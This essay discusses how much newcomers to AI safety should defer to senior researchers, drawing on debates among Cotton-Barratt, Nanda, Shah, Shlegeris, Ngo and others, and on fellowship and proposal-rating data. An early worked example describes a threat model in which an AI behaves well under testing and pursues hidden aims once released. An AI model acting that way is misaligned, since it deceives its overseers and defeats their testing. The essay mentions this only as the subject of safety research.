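# Deference to senior researchers in AI safety and the risk of a monoculture

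## What deference is and why newcomers to AI safety defer

AI safety is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The field is young and many of its large questions are open, so newcomers have to decide early how much to rely on the people who joined before them. Deference means adopting someone else's view in place of one's own, or instead of taking the time to form one. In 2022, people in and around the field argued at length about whether newcomers defer too much.

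Suppose a friend asks a new researcher, three months into a fellowship, when AI will outdo people at almost all intellectual work, and she says 2030. This is her *timeline*, an estimate of when AI of a given ability will arrive. She thinks the danger will come from a system that behaves well while its developers test it and pursues other aims once they release it. This is her *threat model*, an account of how, step by step, AI could cause a catastrophe. Her project looks for signs of such behaviour in a model's internal activity. It belongs to her mentor's *research agenda*, a connected programme of problems and methods that a researcher or group pursues. The friend then asks why 2030 and not 2045, why nobody would notice the system's aims during testing, and why this method is more promising than the alternatives. The researcher can't answer, because she took all of these views from her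 mentor without learning the reasons for them.

She may still be right, since her mentor may have spent years on these questions. Her position is not unusual either. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that most people have no time to form their own views on timelines and asks only that they admit it. One of its model answers is "I don't have independent views and I honestly don't know who to defer to". The post advises against giving only a number, as the researcher did. Her friend cannot tell from the number whether he has heard a second opinion or her mentor's opinion again.

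She lacks an inside view, which in this debate means a view held for reasons one understands and can argue from. *Deference on AI timelines*, the write-up of an October 2022 survey, uses the phrase this way, as another name for an independent impression. Forecasters use it differently. For them, a manager estimating whether a software project will finish within a year takes the inside view if she adds up the remaining tasks. She takes the outside view if she looks up how long similar projects took, which gives her a base rate. Someone who derives an AI timeline from base rates is therefore taking the forecasters' outside view, but still has an inside view in the sense used here if they can explain their choice of comparison.

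An inside view also differs from an all-things-considered view, which is what one believes after giving weight to the opinions of others. A researcher's own reasoning might lead her to a credence (the probability she assigns to a claim) of 20% that such AI arrives by 2030. If several people she respects put it at 60%, she might settle on 40%. The 20% is her inside view and the 40% is her all-things-considered view, and she can honestly report either. The new researcher has only an all-things-considered view, and it consists entirely of other people's opinions.

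### Knowing better and being in charge

In May 2022 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher active in effective altruism (a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible), distinguished two of the reasons people go along with someone else's view.

Epistemic deference is deferring to someone because one thinks they know better. A patient defers this way to a doctor, and a visitor to a town defers to a friend who has been there before about where to get coffee. It lets people use knowledge they haven't acquired themselves. Cotton-Barratt argues that for most questions one can find some person or institution whose judgment, given the same facts, would be better than one's own. Deferring is then correct to the extent that one wants an accurate answer above all else and will make the effort to find out what the better judgment is. Both conditions come in degrees, and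 so does deference. Someone choosing between two jobs might let her friends' opinion decide a close call but overrule them if her own preference is clear.

Deference to authority means going along with a decision because of a role or a social expectation, whether or not one agrees with it or believes the other person knows more. An employee puts up a fire alarm because the boss or the law requires it, and someone helping in a friend's kitchen cuts the carrots the friend's way. This kind of deference helps people coordinate. The programmers on a large software project will never all agree about the main design choices, but the work can go ahead because someone has the authority to decide.

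A newcomer usually has both reasons to defer to a research mentor, and can easily move from one kind of deference to the other. Cotton-Barratt warned that working assumptions people accept because the boss wants the work done that way can become beliefs. He also described an incentive for junior people to present a borrowed position as their own. Senior people like to find that others have reached their position independently, because they take it as a sign of good judgment.

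His remedy was more open deference to authority. People should feel free to take jobs on agendas they do not fully believe in, and to say so. He argued that groups that refuse to coordinate by authority will instead press members to believe the same things, which coordinates them less well and does more damage to their thinking. On this advice, the new researcher could keep her project and tell her friend that she works on it because her mentor asked her to, and that she has not made up her mind about 2030.

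### Why newcomers lean on senior people

Newcomers defer partly because the questions are very broad. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, a fellowship that places new researchers with mentors. The resulting report lists things that would make a researcher well-rounded, including forecasting, the economics of computing power, models of AI development from first principles, and a sense of which threat models are plausible and which agendas address them. A graduate in machine learning may have studied none of these. In governance, much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, such as how an agency really reaches a decision, and people pick it up by working in government.

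Feedback is also slower than in medicine, where a doctor finds out fairly soon whether a treatment worked. Nobody can fully test whether a safety method will hold for a much more capable system until such a system exists, though some predictions about AI can be checked within a year or two. Policy work has a similar problem. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, reports one grantmaker's view that even political advocates have little idea which of their actions helped, and often disagree strongly about it. Slow or unclear feedback makes it hard for newcomers to correct their own opinions, which is a reason to defer. It also makes it hard to find out which senior people have good judgment, and epistemic deference depends on knowing that.

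Newcomers also defer because few senior researchers are available to explain their reasons. According to a MATS report, a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise is a major bottleneck for technical organisations. Even when funding is available, each supervisor can take on only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so organisations hire people who need very little of it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has also called alignment mentorship-constrained. The MATS report is a synthesis of impressions, with few interviews on the governance side. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches the same conclusion, but it relies heavily on MATS's own publications, as its author points out, so it adds less confirmation than it might seem to.

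Application figures are firmer. MATS received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 cohort (*How many applicants made it to each stage?*). Of these, 804 reached review by mentors' groups, at least one group ranked 189 of them, and 126 received offers, or 5.7% of all applications. Three cohorts earlier, MATS had 878 completed applications (*How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*). Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, estimated its acceptance rate at roughly 3.5% in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*. At SPAR, a part-time programme, the most popular project of autumn 2025 drew 249 applications (*Advice for applying*). *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the acceptance rate of many fellowships below 3% and projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete one in 2026.

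These numbers measure competition for places, which can be high even when mentors are not scarce. MATS has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows, so the people who get in are well supplied. Many fellowships also accept fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that admission standards partly limit numbers. The shortage of mentors probably matters more outside the programmes, for graduates who look for work at organisations where nobody is free to supervise them and for rejected applicants. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) examined rejection letters from some 20 organisations and found that almost half recommended BlueDot, a provider of introductory courses. A rejected applicant may have no senior researcher to question and have to rely on what she reads. Cotton-Barratt called the extreme case deferring with zero bandwidth, when a person follows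 what she imagines an expert would say, based on an article.

Getting a place does not remove the problem either. Fellows at Pivotal meet their mentor one-to-one each week, about nine times in total, and the project takes priority in those meetings. A mentor has time to correct an experiment, but going through the whole case for a timeline and a threat model is harder to fit in.

Newcomers also have a career motive to agree with senior researchers. MATS heard in interviews that organisations that would be badly hurt by a hiring mistake trust direct experience of working with someone, or a strong endorsement from a colleague they know, above credentials, interviews and even publications. In the fellowship's own selection data, MATS (2026) found that references from people at AI safety organisations counted for more than any other type of reference. Employers now mostly want people who can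 quickly run experiments on an established agenda. MATS suspects that the field would gain more from people who set new agendas, and most of the technical organisations it interviewed expect such people to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experimental work. For now, a newcomer's next job depends on impressing a few senior people by doing well at work those people chose. Disagreeing with them could therefore hurt a newcomer's job prospects, although this does not show that newcomers shade their opinions to please anyone.

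### A culture of deference?

Newcomers' habit of deferring may come partly from effective altruism, where much of AI safety recruited. In *Deference Culture in EA*, Joey Savoie (2022) argued that the movement has a strong culture of deference and traced it to organisations like GiveWell, which evaluates charities so that donors don't have to. A typical donor does best by following GiveWell's research. But Savoie, who helped found the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, thought the habit had spread too far, because he kept meeting highly involved people who deferred on their choice of cause or career without looking into it. His evidence is those conversations, and he gives no count of such people.

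Savoie thinks the right amount of deference depends on how much someone knows and how much time they will put in, so he did not tell everyone to defer less. In his analogy, a driver who has never looked under the bonnet should trust the mechanic, but a hobbyist who means to spend thousands of hours on cars may find that the local mechanic knows surprisingly little about a rare engine part. He also gives two examples from the movement. John has read one book, has a settled career elsewhere and gives 10% of his income to charities that GiveWell recommends, which Savoie thinks is ideal. Sally has worked in the movement for years, sees problems with how it makes grants and knows of unusual opportunities, yet she splits her donations evenly between the movement's funds because she assumes the full-time grantmakers know better. Savoie considers this a real loss. He would also defer more readily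 on how to save lives cheaply than on how to trade lives saved against income, since the second answer rests largely on values.

A person starting a career in AI safety has little expertise, so she has good reason to defer to senior researchers at first. That reason weakens each year as she learns more.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who works on AI timelines, asked in the comments what Savoie was comparing the movement with. He wrote that the graduate students and law students he had known perhaps deferred just as much, but they would just say "I think X", whereas effective altruists flag that they are deferring. A commenter called Judith accepted that description but replied that the movement still defers a lot by the standards it claims for itself. Kokotajlo agreed and added that deference on timelines had particularly frustrated him. The comparison with other groups is therefore unsettled,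 but it matters less than it seems to, because deference can do harm in AI safety even if it is just as common elsewhere.

Stefan Schubert, another commenter, thought that many effective altruists defer too little. He argued that people tend to overrate their own beliefs, and that when deciding what to do they should, as a first approximation, give others' beliefs the same weight as their own. He said he could not demonstrate a case of too little deference, because any example depends on what one already thinks is effective. Savoie answered with cases where ignoring experienced people had turned out well, including his own organisation and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed that November, so at least one of his examples now supports Schubert's view.

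A commenter called Emrik raised a more technical problem with equal weighting. Suppose two people both start at odds of 1:6 on some claim. One sees evidence that moves her to 2:1, and the other sees separate evidence that moves him to 1:2. Under equal weighting, she would lower her odds towards his. But his evidence tripled his odds, and since it is new to her, it should triple hers too, to 6:1. She should therefore become more confident after talking to someone less confident than she is. This works only if she knows where he started and that his evidence is separate from hers. If he got his 1:2 from somebody else, she may be counting evidence she already has, which is one way that information cascades (runs of people who each follow the opinions already stated) go wrong. Flagging deference helps prevent this double counting, which is a better reason to do it than good manners.

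Emrik also thought that the right amount of deference depends on a person's role. Someone who allocates money needs accurate beliefs and should freely adopt them from others. Someone looking for new ideas on an unsolved problem should partly avoid thinking what everyone else thinks, because ten people searching the same place helps little. Another commenter, tamgent, guessed that deferring more might sometimes be the most rational choice for an individual, even though the movement would be more resilient if people deferred less.

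The worry about newcomers deferring combines two claims. The first is that deference harms the newcomer's own work. She learns more slowly, chooses projects for reasons she cannot check and does not notice when those reasons stop applying. The second is that deference turns the field into a monoculture, in which one error affects most of the research. Either claim could be true without the other. If a hundred newcomers copied a hundred mentors with different views, they might all do poor work, but the field would still be varied. If they all copied the single best mentor, the field would be uniform, though each might do better work than she would have done alone until that mentor turned out to be wrong.

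## Should a newcomer defer? The arguments on each side

The case for deferring to senior researchers depends on three premises: their views are more accurate than a newcomer's, the newcomer can tell whom to trust, and someone who adopts a view also gains what makes it valuable.

### Are senior researchers more accurate?

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that people should give their own opinion almost no extra weight just because it is theirs. Lewis was writing about belief in general. In his main example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges of trees and have told each other all their reasons, but Adam is still 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice only 40%. An outsider who knows nothing about trees has no reason to favour either and would say 60%. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, since they have no better reason than the outsider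 to think one of them is the better judge. Adam's 80% already reflects what he noticed about the leaves, so leaning back towards it because of the leaves would count that evidence twice.

A newcomer and a senior researcher are not equals, so when they disagree, the newcomer should move further toward the other's view. Lewis compares the extreme case to owning a sundial when someone nearby has an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, you learn practically nothing more about the time from the sundial. Showing that the experts are biased or have predicted badly doesn't help the newcomer much, because she still has to show that she is less biased or has predicted better.

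Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), came to a similar conclusion from experience in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022). As a newcomer he kept hearing that he needed inside views, and the pressure almost made him give up on the field. He now doubts that accuracy is a good reason to form them, because it isn't hard to find smarter people who have thought about each problem for longer. In a shorter post he added that an inside view just feels like how the world is. But many people find their own inside views compelling even though those views contradict one another, so inside views must feel true more often than they are true.

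That applies to senior researchers as well. If five of them hold five incompatible views about which agenda matters most, at least four are wrong. The premise could still be true, because a newcomer might do even worse. But the disagreement should affect what she believes. Lewis's rule of thumb is to believe the experts when they agree and to have little confidence in any answer when they don't. By this rule, the new researcher who took "2030" from her mentor should be less sure of it than her mentor is. Lewis's argument supports deferring to experts as a whole, and he complained that effective altruists and the related rationalist community already defer far too much to a few "thought leaders".

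He also admitted that it can be hard to say who the experts are. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have said that a vastly more powerful explosive was not on the way, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said that it was. It is similarly hard to identify the experts on AI timelines, since safety researchers, other machine learning researchers, economists and professional forecasters all have some claim to expertise. Commenting on a 2020 post about deference, Richard Ngo pointed out that experience in a community can even make a person's views worse. On any issue where effective altruists are systematically wrong, those who have been around longest will tend to have the worst opinions, and other effective altruists won't notice because they share those opinions.

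In *TASTE* (August 2026), Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton report some data on how far people in the field agree. They wanted to know whether AI models can judge safety research proposals, so they recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to provide human judgments for comparison. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, and four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

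Before the discussions, two researchers who each had a preference between two proposals agreed 53% of the time, about what chance would give. If one proposal in each pair really was better, one of the two researchers was wrong in the 47% of cases where they disagreed, so the average researcher was right at most 76.5% of the time. If their errors were independent, the average researcher was right about 62% of the time.

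Discussion alone did not raise agreement. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgments that a researcher still held with "strong" confidence after discussion, and there were just 58 such comparisons. Each judgment was compared with those of researchers from the other pair, so the rise is not just a result of partners persuading each other.

Baig and colleagues also estimate expert human performance at a higher figure, 77%, but this comes from cases they chose for being clear. They kept pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart, and they limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Often nobody else had scored both proposals in a pair, so they took a score for each from researchers in the other discussion group and checked whether the same proposal came out ahead. It did in 77% of the 85 pairs without a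 tie. Dropping different pairs to meet the limit gives results between 70% and 82%. A stricter measure, using only pairs where another researcher scored both proposals, gave 83% agreement but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. One researcher supplied about 40% of the preferences that the others were checked against.

These figures measure agreement, and people can agree and be wrong. They may also understate what experts can do, because the researchers had about six minutes per proposal in the solo stage, and nearly three-quarters of all scores were a 2 or a 3, so many choices must have been close. Few newcomers would call someone with six months' experience senior. Since no newcomers took part, the study can't show whether experience helps.

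Baig and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons for 129 disagreements in the transcripts. In 17%, somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9%, somebody didn't know of relevant earlier work. Discussion can fix these problems. But 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and 21% from different ways of weighing importance, novelty and feasibility. A newcomer who asks one researcher which of two projects is better may therefore mostly be learning about that person's expectations and priorities. It would help her to ask how confident the researcher is and whether they have debated the question with anyone.

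Senior researchers are probably more accurate than newcomers on average, especially on technical questions. Their advantage in choosing between research agendas may be small, and nobody has measured it.

### Can a newcomer tell whom to trust?

In his shorter post, Nanda proposed two simple ways to defer. A newcomer could list five smart, high-status alignment researchers, then either take their majority vote on every question or pick one at random and believe everything that person believes. He thought neither method was great, but predicted that both would be more accurate than the vast majority of inside views.

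If five people think independently and each is right 62% of the time on yes-or-no questions, their majority vote is right about 72% of the time. The vote is no more accurate than any one of them if they all got their opinions from the same person.

Voting question by question can also produce a set of opinions that contradict each other. Suppose three of the five expect AI that outdoes people by 2030, and three expect that adequate safety methods won't exist by then, but only one expects both. Each prediction then wins a majority, but a majority also denies that both will come true. One person's opinions are more likely to be consistent, which matters a good deal to someone planning research around them.

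Nanda separates what to believe from what to work on. In his toy example, ten good researchers all believe different things, and a newcomer gives each a 10% chance of being right. She should keep those estimates, but she will get much more done if she picks one researcher at random and works as if that person were right, even though that person is probably wrong.

Both of Nanda's methods depend on the list of five, and a newcomer making that list mostly sees status. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen recalls that when people asked in 2016 why he was working on decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, he gave them a long technical rationale. He now wishes he had said that it was mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of advanced AI, was working on it. He still considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker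 on the subject, but he suspects that deference to Yudkowsky led people to put too much into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerous systems.

Wei Dai, who had argued against Yudkowsky's strategy at the time, replied that the mistakes were obvious even then. One was the idea that a small team could win a race to build AI while also doing the work of making it safe. Dai suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to strategic questions but less good at choosing a strategy, and that people had deferred to his choices because his explanations were good. Benson-Tilsen disagreed, and thought the explanations were themselves strong evidence of strategic ability. If two people with years in the field can't agree on how good Yudkowsky's judgment was, a newcomer in 2016 had little chance of working it out.

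A newcomer can make some checks without mastering the subject. Nanda suggests asking how much feedback a person gets from the world, and whether they would know if they were wrong. He is more comfortable disagreeing with moral philosophers than with algebraic geometers, because mathematicians find out whether their proofs work. By this test, a newcomer can trust an experienced interpretability researcher about which experiments tend to fail, but that researcher has had much less chance to find out whether interpretability will prevent a catastrophe. Benson-Tilsen, in *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), adds that people who defer should be able to say what would end their trust, such as visible errors in important parts of an expert's case, or a history of plausible arguments that turned out to be wrong.

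A newcomer can often tell whom to trust about experiments and methods. This is much harder with timelines and threat models, where she is also most tempted to defer.

### What a borrowed opinion leaves out

Benson-Tilsen's *Dangers of deference* (2022) argues that a newcomer may gain little by copying someone's opinion, even if that person is right, because the opinion comes without the detail that produced it. The newcomer can't use it well to decide what to do and can't tell which new evidence should change it.

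Between 2016 and 2023, a participant in the dialogue *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* took AlphaZero, a system that taught itself board games, as strong evidence that an AI could be brilliant at strategy without being good at morality. They now think that, in practice, the most efficient way for an AI to gain strategic ability involves learning nearly all human concepts, which makes alignment "much much easier than I had thought". Someone who adopted their pessimistic conclusion in 2020 without learning the reason for it could not have foreseen this change and might still hold that conclusion today.

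Benson-Tilsen also thinks that deferring weakens the motive to learn. A newcomer who will go along with her mentor regardless of what she learns has less reason to investigate, and she may work with less conviction because she can't see for herself why the work is good. He warns that people who defer often guess at others' beliefs from their behaviour and then adopt the guess. A newcomer might infer from her mentor's project that it addresses the most important problem in the field, when the mentor chose it because it was fun or suited their skills. Benson-Tilsen offers no measurements of these effects, and the effect on motivation surely varies, since some people work harder for a mentor they trust.

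Cotton-Barratt described a related failure, in which deferring to a better judge leads to a worse decision because the two people can't tell each other enough. The newcomer may know more about her situation than she can explain, or the right decision may involve more detail than the senior person can pass back. He thinks this happens more often with questions about what to do than with questions of fact. A mentor can give a forecast like "2030" in a second, but a weekly meeting is too short to convey years of judgment about how to run a project.

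He also thinks deferring can slow learning, since people who act on their own ideas find out sooner where those ideas fail. Someone who forgets that she took a belief from others may not notice when she knows enough to judge it herself. He still recommends deferring early on in an established subject, provided the learner stays curious about why the teaching might be true. He is less sure what to advise in areas with no agreed way of measuring progress, which include much of AI safety.

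Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, made the best case against borrowing views in a reply to Nanda's shorter post. He thought Nanda had missed the main reason to form inside views, which is that they lead to better research. In his example, Bob is new and asks Alice, an expert, what to work on. She says "robustness of neural networks", which is shorthand for a more detailed idea. If Bob starts a robustness project straight away, he will probably improve some kind of robustness that Alice did not mean, and Shah puts his chance of valuable progress at perhaps 1%. If Bob instead thinks the problem through and concludes that a different topic matters more, Alice is still more likely to be right about which topic is better. But Bob's chance of valuable progress on the topic he understands might be 50%, so robustness would have to be 50 times as valuable to make up the difference, and it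 probably isn't. Shah advises newcomers to use senior researchers' views to decide what to think about, but not what to believe.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. The 1% assumes that Bob works alone. Shah added that if Alice is around to mentor him, Bob could carry out her agenda, and that this would probably do more good than either of the other options. If her guidance raised his chance to 25%, robustness would only need to be twice as valuable.

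Nanda largely agreed. He had also been writing for people in policy, operations and community building, and had often seen others push them to form inside views they didn't need. He accepted that inside views matter for would-be researchers, but thought they could form them on the job, under a mentor. Shah could think of people without inside views who worked on projects under mentors who had them, but could not immediately think of any who had done great independent research. The two therefore roughly agreed that a newcomer can start work by relying on an attentive mentor's views, but needs to understand why her project matters if she works alone.

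A similar exchange took place under a post by MATS, which had listed the risk that its scholars would defer to mentors and fail to examine important assumptions. A commenter thought that discouraging deference would do more harm than deference does. MATS had also worried about an influx of naive opinions, which the commenter attributed partly to newcomers learning their research habits from equally inexperienced peers. The commenter argued that if the field is making any progress, it should have a growing number of experienced people to learn from, and wanted mentors who were willing to teach.

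In its reply, MATS said the field would fill with naive and overconfident opinions if nobody absorbed the experts' thinking, so it selects people who can learn from mentors. It also has scholars question their assumptions and debate with peers, because it said the field would get stuck in its existing approaches if everyone absorbed that thinking and stopped there.

The commenter is right that newcomers need to learn from experienced people, but this is a stronger argument for mentorship than for adopting a mentor's beliefs. A mentor who teaches her reasons, and not just her conclusions, gives a newcomer the means to disagree with her later.

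### Marking the borrowed steps

In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, the post on which Ngo commented, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2020) offers a way to defer without losing track of the argument. He entered the field because of a short argument: superintelligence would be a big deal, and nobody knew what goal to give it, so it might be valuable to work that out. He later saw that this skipped several steps. For example, it assumed that people could do useful technical work before knowing what kind of technology advanced AI would use. He still believes the conclusion and doesn't regret accepting it quickly. He thinks his mistake was not realising that he had only a sketch of an argument.

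Shlegeris compares this to the difference between a proof and a proof sketch in mathematics. In Lean, a program that checks proofs, a user can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and the program accepts that step for the time being and checks the rest. He wants people to know where the sorrys are in their own beliefs. "Nick Bostrom says so" can be one of the steps. A person who writes it down may go on believing exactly what she believed before, but she now knows what kind of information could change her mind. People who don't know where their sorrys are, he warns, repeat arguments where they don't apply and fail to notice when a counterargument should persuade them.

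The new researcher could treat her timeline this way. Her sketch might look like this, with made-up probabilities.

| Step | Status | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems have been completing longer and longer tasks | Understood: she has read the studies and can explain the measurements | A flaw in the measurements |
| The trend will continue until 2030 (70%) | Borrowed from her mentor | A shortage of chips, money or electricity |
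| If it does, AI will outdo people at almost all intellectual work by then (60%) | Borrowed from a forecaster she reads | Weak results on work that is hard to grade |
| The chance of such AI by 2030 is therefore about 42% | Understood: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | A route to such AI that doesn't depend on the trend |

When her friend asks why 2030, she can now explain two of the steps and say whom she trusts for the other two. If her mentor lowers the 70% to 40%, she can work out that her own figure falls to 24%. One weakness of the method, shown in the last row, is that a single chain leaves out other ways for the conclusion to come true. On practical questions, Shlegeris himself prefers to weigh many separate arguments, and lets his overall view shift slowly as each gains or loses support.

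Nanda and Shah discussed a similar case. Nanda imagined understanding why short timelines follow if current trends continue, but not why people expect those trends to continue. He thought he would understand the view fairly well and might be comfortable deferring on the rest. Shah replied that Nanda would be missing part of the view, and that any decision he based on the view should account for his uncertainty about that part.

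A newcomer doesn't have to work out for herself every step of an argument that she has taken on trust. Nanda points out that forecasts of AI timelines draw on economics, hardware, finance, politics and more, and guesses that nobody is close to expert in all of them. He thinks an interpretability researcher needs an inside view about interpretability more than one about timelines. Shah agrees for someone who has already chosen a field, but thinks that choosing one takes a broader view.

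Shlegeris asked a safety researcher how their project would make powerful AI easier to align if it went as well as possible, and the researcher hadn't really thought about it. The new researcher's project may be worth doing whether such AI arrives in 2030 or 2035, but it is much less useful if models don't develop hidden aims or if her method can't detect them. She borrowed both assumptions from her mentor too, and she should examine them before she spends much time on the arrival date.

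## Richard Ngo on forming a view and using other people's

Much like the new researcher, Richard Ngo entered AI safety with arguments he had not checked. He became involved in effective altruism at Oxford at the end of 2014 and moved towards safety research over the next few years. In *Lessons from my time in Effective Altruism* (2021), he recalls taking several arguments for granted without analysing them closely enough to notice a problem, and he later came to think they were false. He had also assumed that the field would make far more sense from the inside, but after two years as a research engineer on the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, he still saw unresolved questions and some mistakes in its basic premises.

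Ngo's thinking changed when he began, during his master's degree, to write about the questions that interested him instead of only reading about them. He wishes he had started sooner. He had little to contribute at first, but he found that the edge of what anyone knew was often much closer than he had expected. Writing probably helps because a reader can accept an argument without noticing a missing step, but someone who has to explain the argument will get stuck there. Writing is therefore a good way to find the "sorrys" that Shlegeris wants people to mark. The evidence here is Ngo's memory of his own career. When a commenter drew nearly opposite lessons on other points, Ngo replied that advice like his is overfitted to his own experience.

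In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), Ngo tells people with little research experience that their main priority should be to find the best mentor they can, even if that mentor works outside alignment, as most of the best researchers then did. They should look for work that gives them quick feedback on their progress, such as replicating a published result and then trying to improve on it. He discourages junior people from purely conceptual research. They should assume that it is useless until it leads to code or theorems, and that they will have to produce these themselves. Senior researchers may be able to think mainly at a high level, because they have intuitions from hands-on work.

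In governance, he advises newcomers to pick one topic and try to become an expert on it. He lists about two dozen topics that he thought had no expert, including how to detect data centres and how to stop thieves from copying a model. He thought a beginner who both read and wrote about one of these topics might add something new within six months, and could turn to broad strategy later.

Under this advice, a newcomer learns research skills from a mentor, can see from her results whether they work, and develops her own judgment on a question small enough to master. But Ngo also judges whole agendas, naming three that he thinks many newcomers overrate. One is John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds will arrive at many of the same concepts. Ngo links to critiques of each agenda, which newcomers can read to start forming their own opinions instead of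 deferring to his.

Good mentors have probably become harder to get since then. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years. It also reports that safety research is becoming more common in ordinary computer science departments, which makes Ngo's suggestion to look outside the field more practical.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's estimates

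Ngo developed his general account of deference after an argument about one senior figure, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had begun to say publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. In June 2022, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on the subject. He was especially concerned about new members of the community, who may be quick to defer to well-known people and unaware of how widely views in the field vary. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky had not asked anyone to defer to him and had often warned against it.

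Garfinkel's evidence was a list of confident predictions. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a few programmers with little computing power to find some key insights and build an AI that would soon transform the world. Progress since then has depended on huge amounts of computing power.

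Garfinkel said that he had picked out Yudkowsky's bad predictions and that a full survey would look better. He later conceded that he had done little to weigh this record against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insights, so his conclusion about how much to defer lacked support. He still thought it natural and rational for newcomers to defer to people who know more, so he wanted people to publicly discuss the track records of influential thinkers.

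In the comments, Ngo agreed that some people defer too much to Yudkowsky and that there is a good case that Yudkowsky is overconfident. But he thought that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that others look better mainly because they have made no big claims. He wanted people to defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's. He argued that in big-picture forecasting, deference mainly helps people decide which ideas to take seriously, and that exact probabilities matter much less.

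Garfinkel replied that someone can be an unusually original thinker without giving unusually reliable estimates. The community already took AI risk seriously, so it now needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was nearer 5% or 99%. He later added that being early can count against a person, since overconfidence is one way to be early. Someone who started out dismissive but changed their mind has at least shown some openness to evidence.

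Rohin Shah thought that Ngo's position suited researchers better than people who have to make decisions now. For example, a funder might be considering whether to move nearly all the money for preventing pandemics into AI safety. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing a pandemic that would cause extinction matters in only one future in 10,000, so the work loses almost all its value. If the chance is 50%, it loses only half.

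Shah had heard the 99.99% figure second-hand, and others in the thread doubted that it was Yudkowsky's real estimate. One participant guessed about 95%, and thought the higher figure applied only if Yudkowsky's claims were never too pessimistic. At 95%, the value of the pandemic work would fall twentyfold, compared with twofold at 50%. Shah's argument still holds at the lower figure, though the example is much less dramatic.

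Ngo answered with a calculation about another of Shah's examples, an imagined organisation for solving Yudkowsky's health problems so that he could get more done. Ngo assumed that its value depends mainly on whether a few claims behind Yudkowsky's research are right. Say that Yudkowsky puts this at 90%, while Ngo and every other safety researcher put it at 10%. Someone who gives Yudkowsky no special weight will use about 0.1. Someone else might halve his 90% to correct for overconfidence, give the result 30% of the weight, and give the other researchers 70%:

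0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

The answer is about 0.2, so the disagreement over how far to trust Yudkowsky only doubles the estimate. Ngo thought a factor of two was negligible compared with the other uncertainties in funding alignment work. He made a similar argument in his 2023 career advice. A very successful quantitative model might raise his credence in some claim from 25% to 75%, a factor of three, but one governance plan could be ten or a hundred times as effective as another.

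Shah objected that Ngo's method would make almost any two projects look similar. If one person is 70% sure that the advocates of deworming are right and another is 50% sure, the method puts their estimates of its value only a factor of 1.4 apart. Shah was right about the calculation as Ngo first presented it. That calculation compares probabilities and assumes that everyone agrees how much good the project would do if Yudkowsky were right, but people often disagree most about the size of the benefit. Ngo replied that he wanted to work out what overall course of action follows from each person's view and then find a compromise, rather than estimate the value of projects one by one.

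### Combining advice instead of probabilities

Ngo (2022) set out this proposal in full that July in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*. He uses "worldview" to mean a connected set of beliefs and heuristics that produces its own opinions, such as an ideology, a scientific paradigm or one person's perspective. Ideally, people would merge the worldviews they take seriously into one coherent picture, but Ngo asks what they should do when they lack the time or understanding to do that.

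The usual method is to estimate how accurate each worldview is, average their credences weighted by accuracy, and base decisions on the averages. Ngo illustrates what can go wrong with the example of a student who is thinking of applying to MIT. Suppose her teacher and her uncle, whom she trusts equally, give her the following estimates. The numbers are made up.

| | She gets in | She is happy there, if she gets in | Both |
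|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Uncle | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Her average for each question | 47.5% | 50% | about 24% |

She ends up far more hopeful than either of them because she has missed that the two questions are linked. If she gets in, her teacher was probably the better judge of her prospects, and her teacher expects her to be unhappy there. She could avoid the mistake by averaging only the final column, 9% and 4.5%, which gives 6.75%. Ngo accepts that a careful person would average only the final results, but he thinks people who defer usually average claim by claim. The example is therefore a good argument against careless averaging, but it isn't enough reason to give up averaging altogether.

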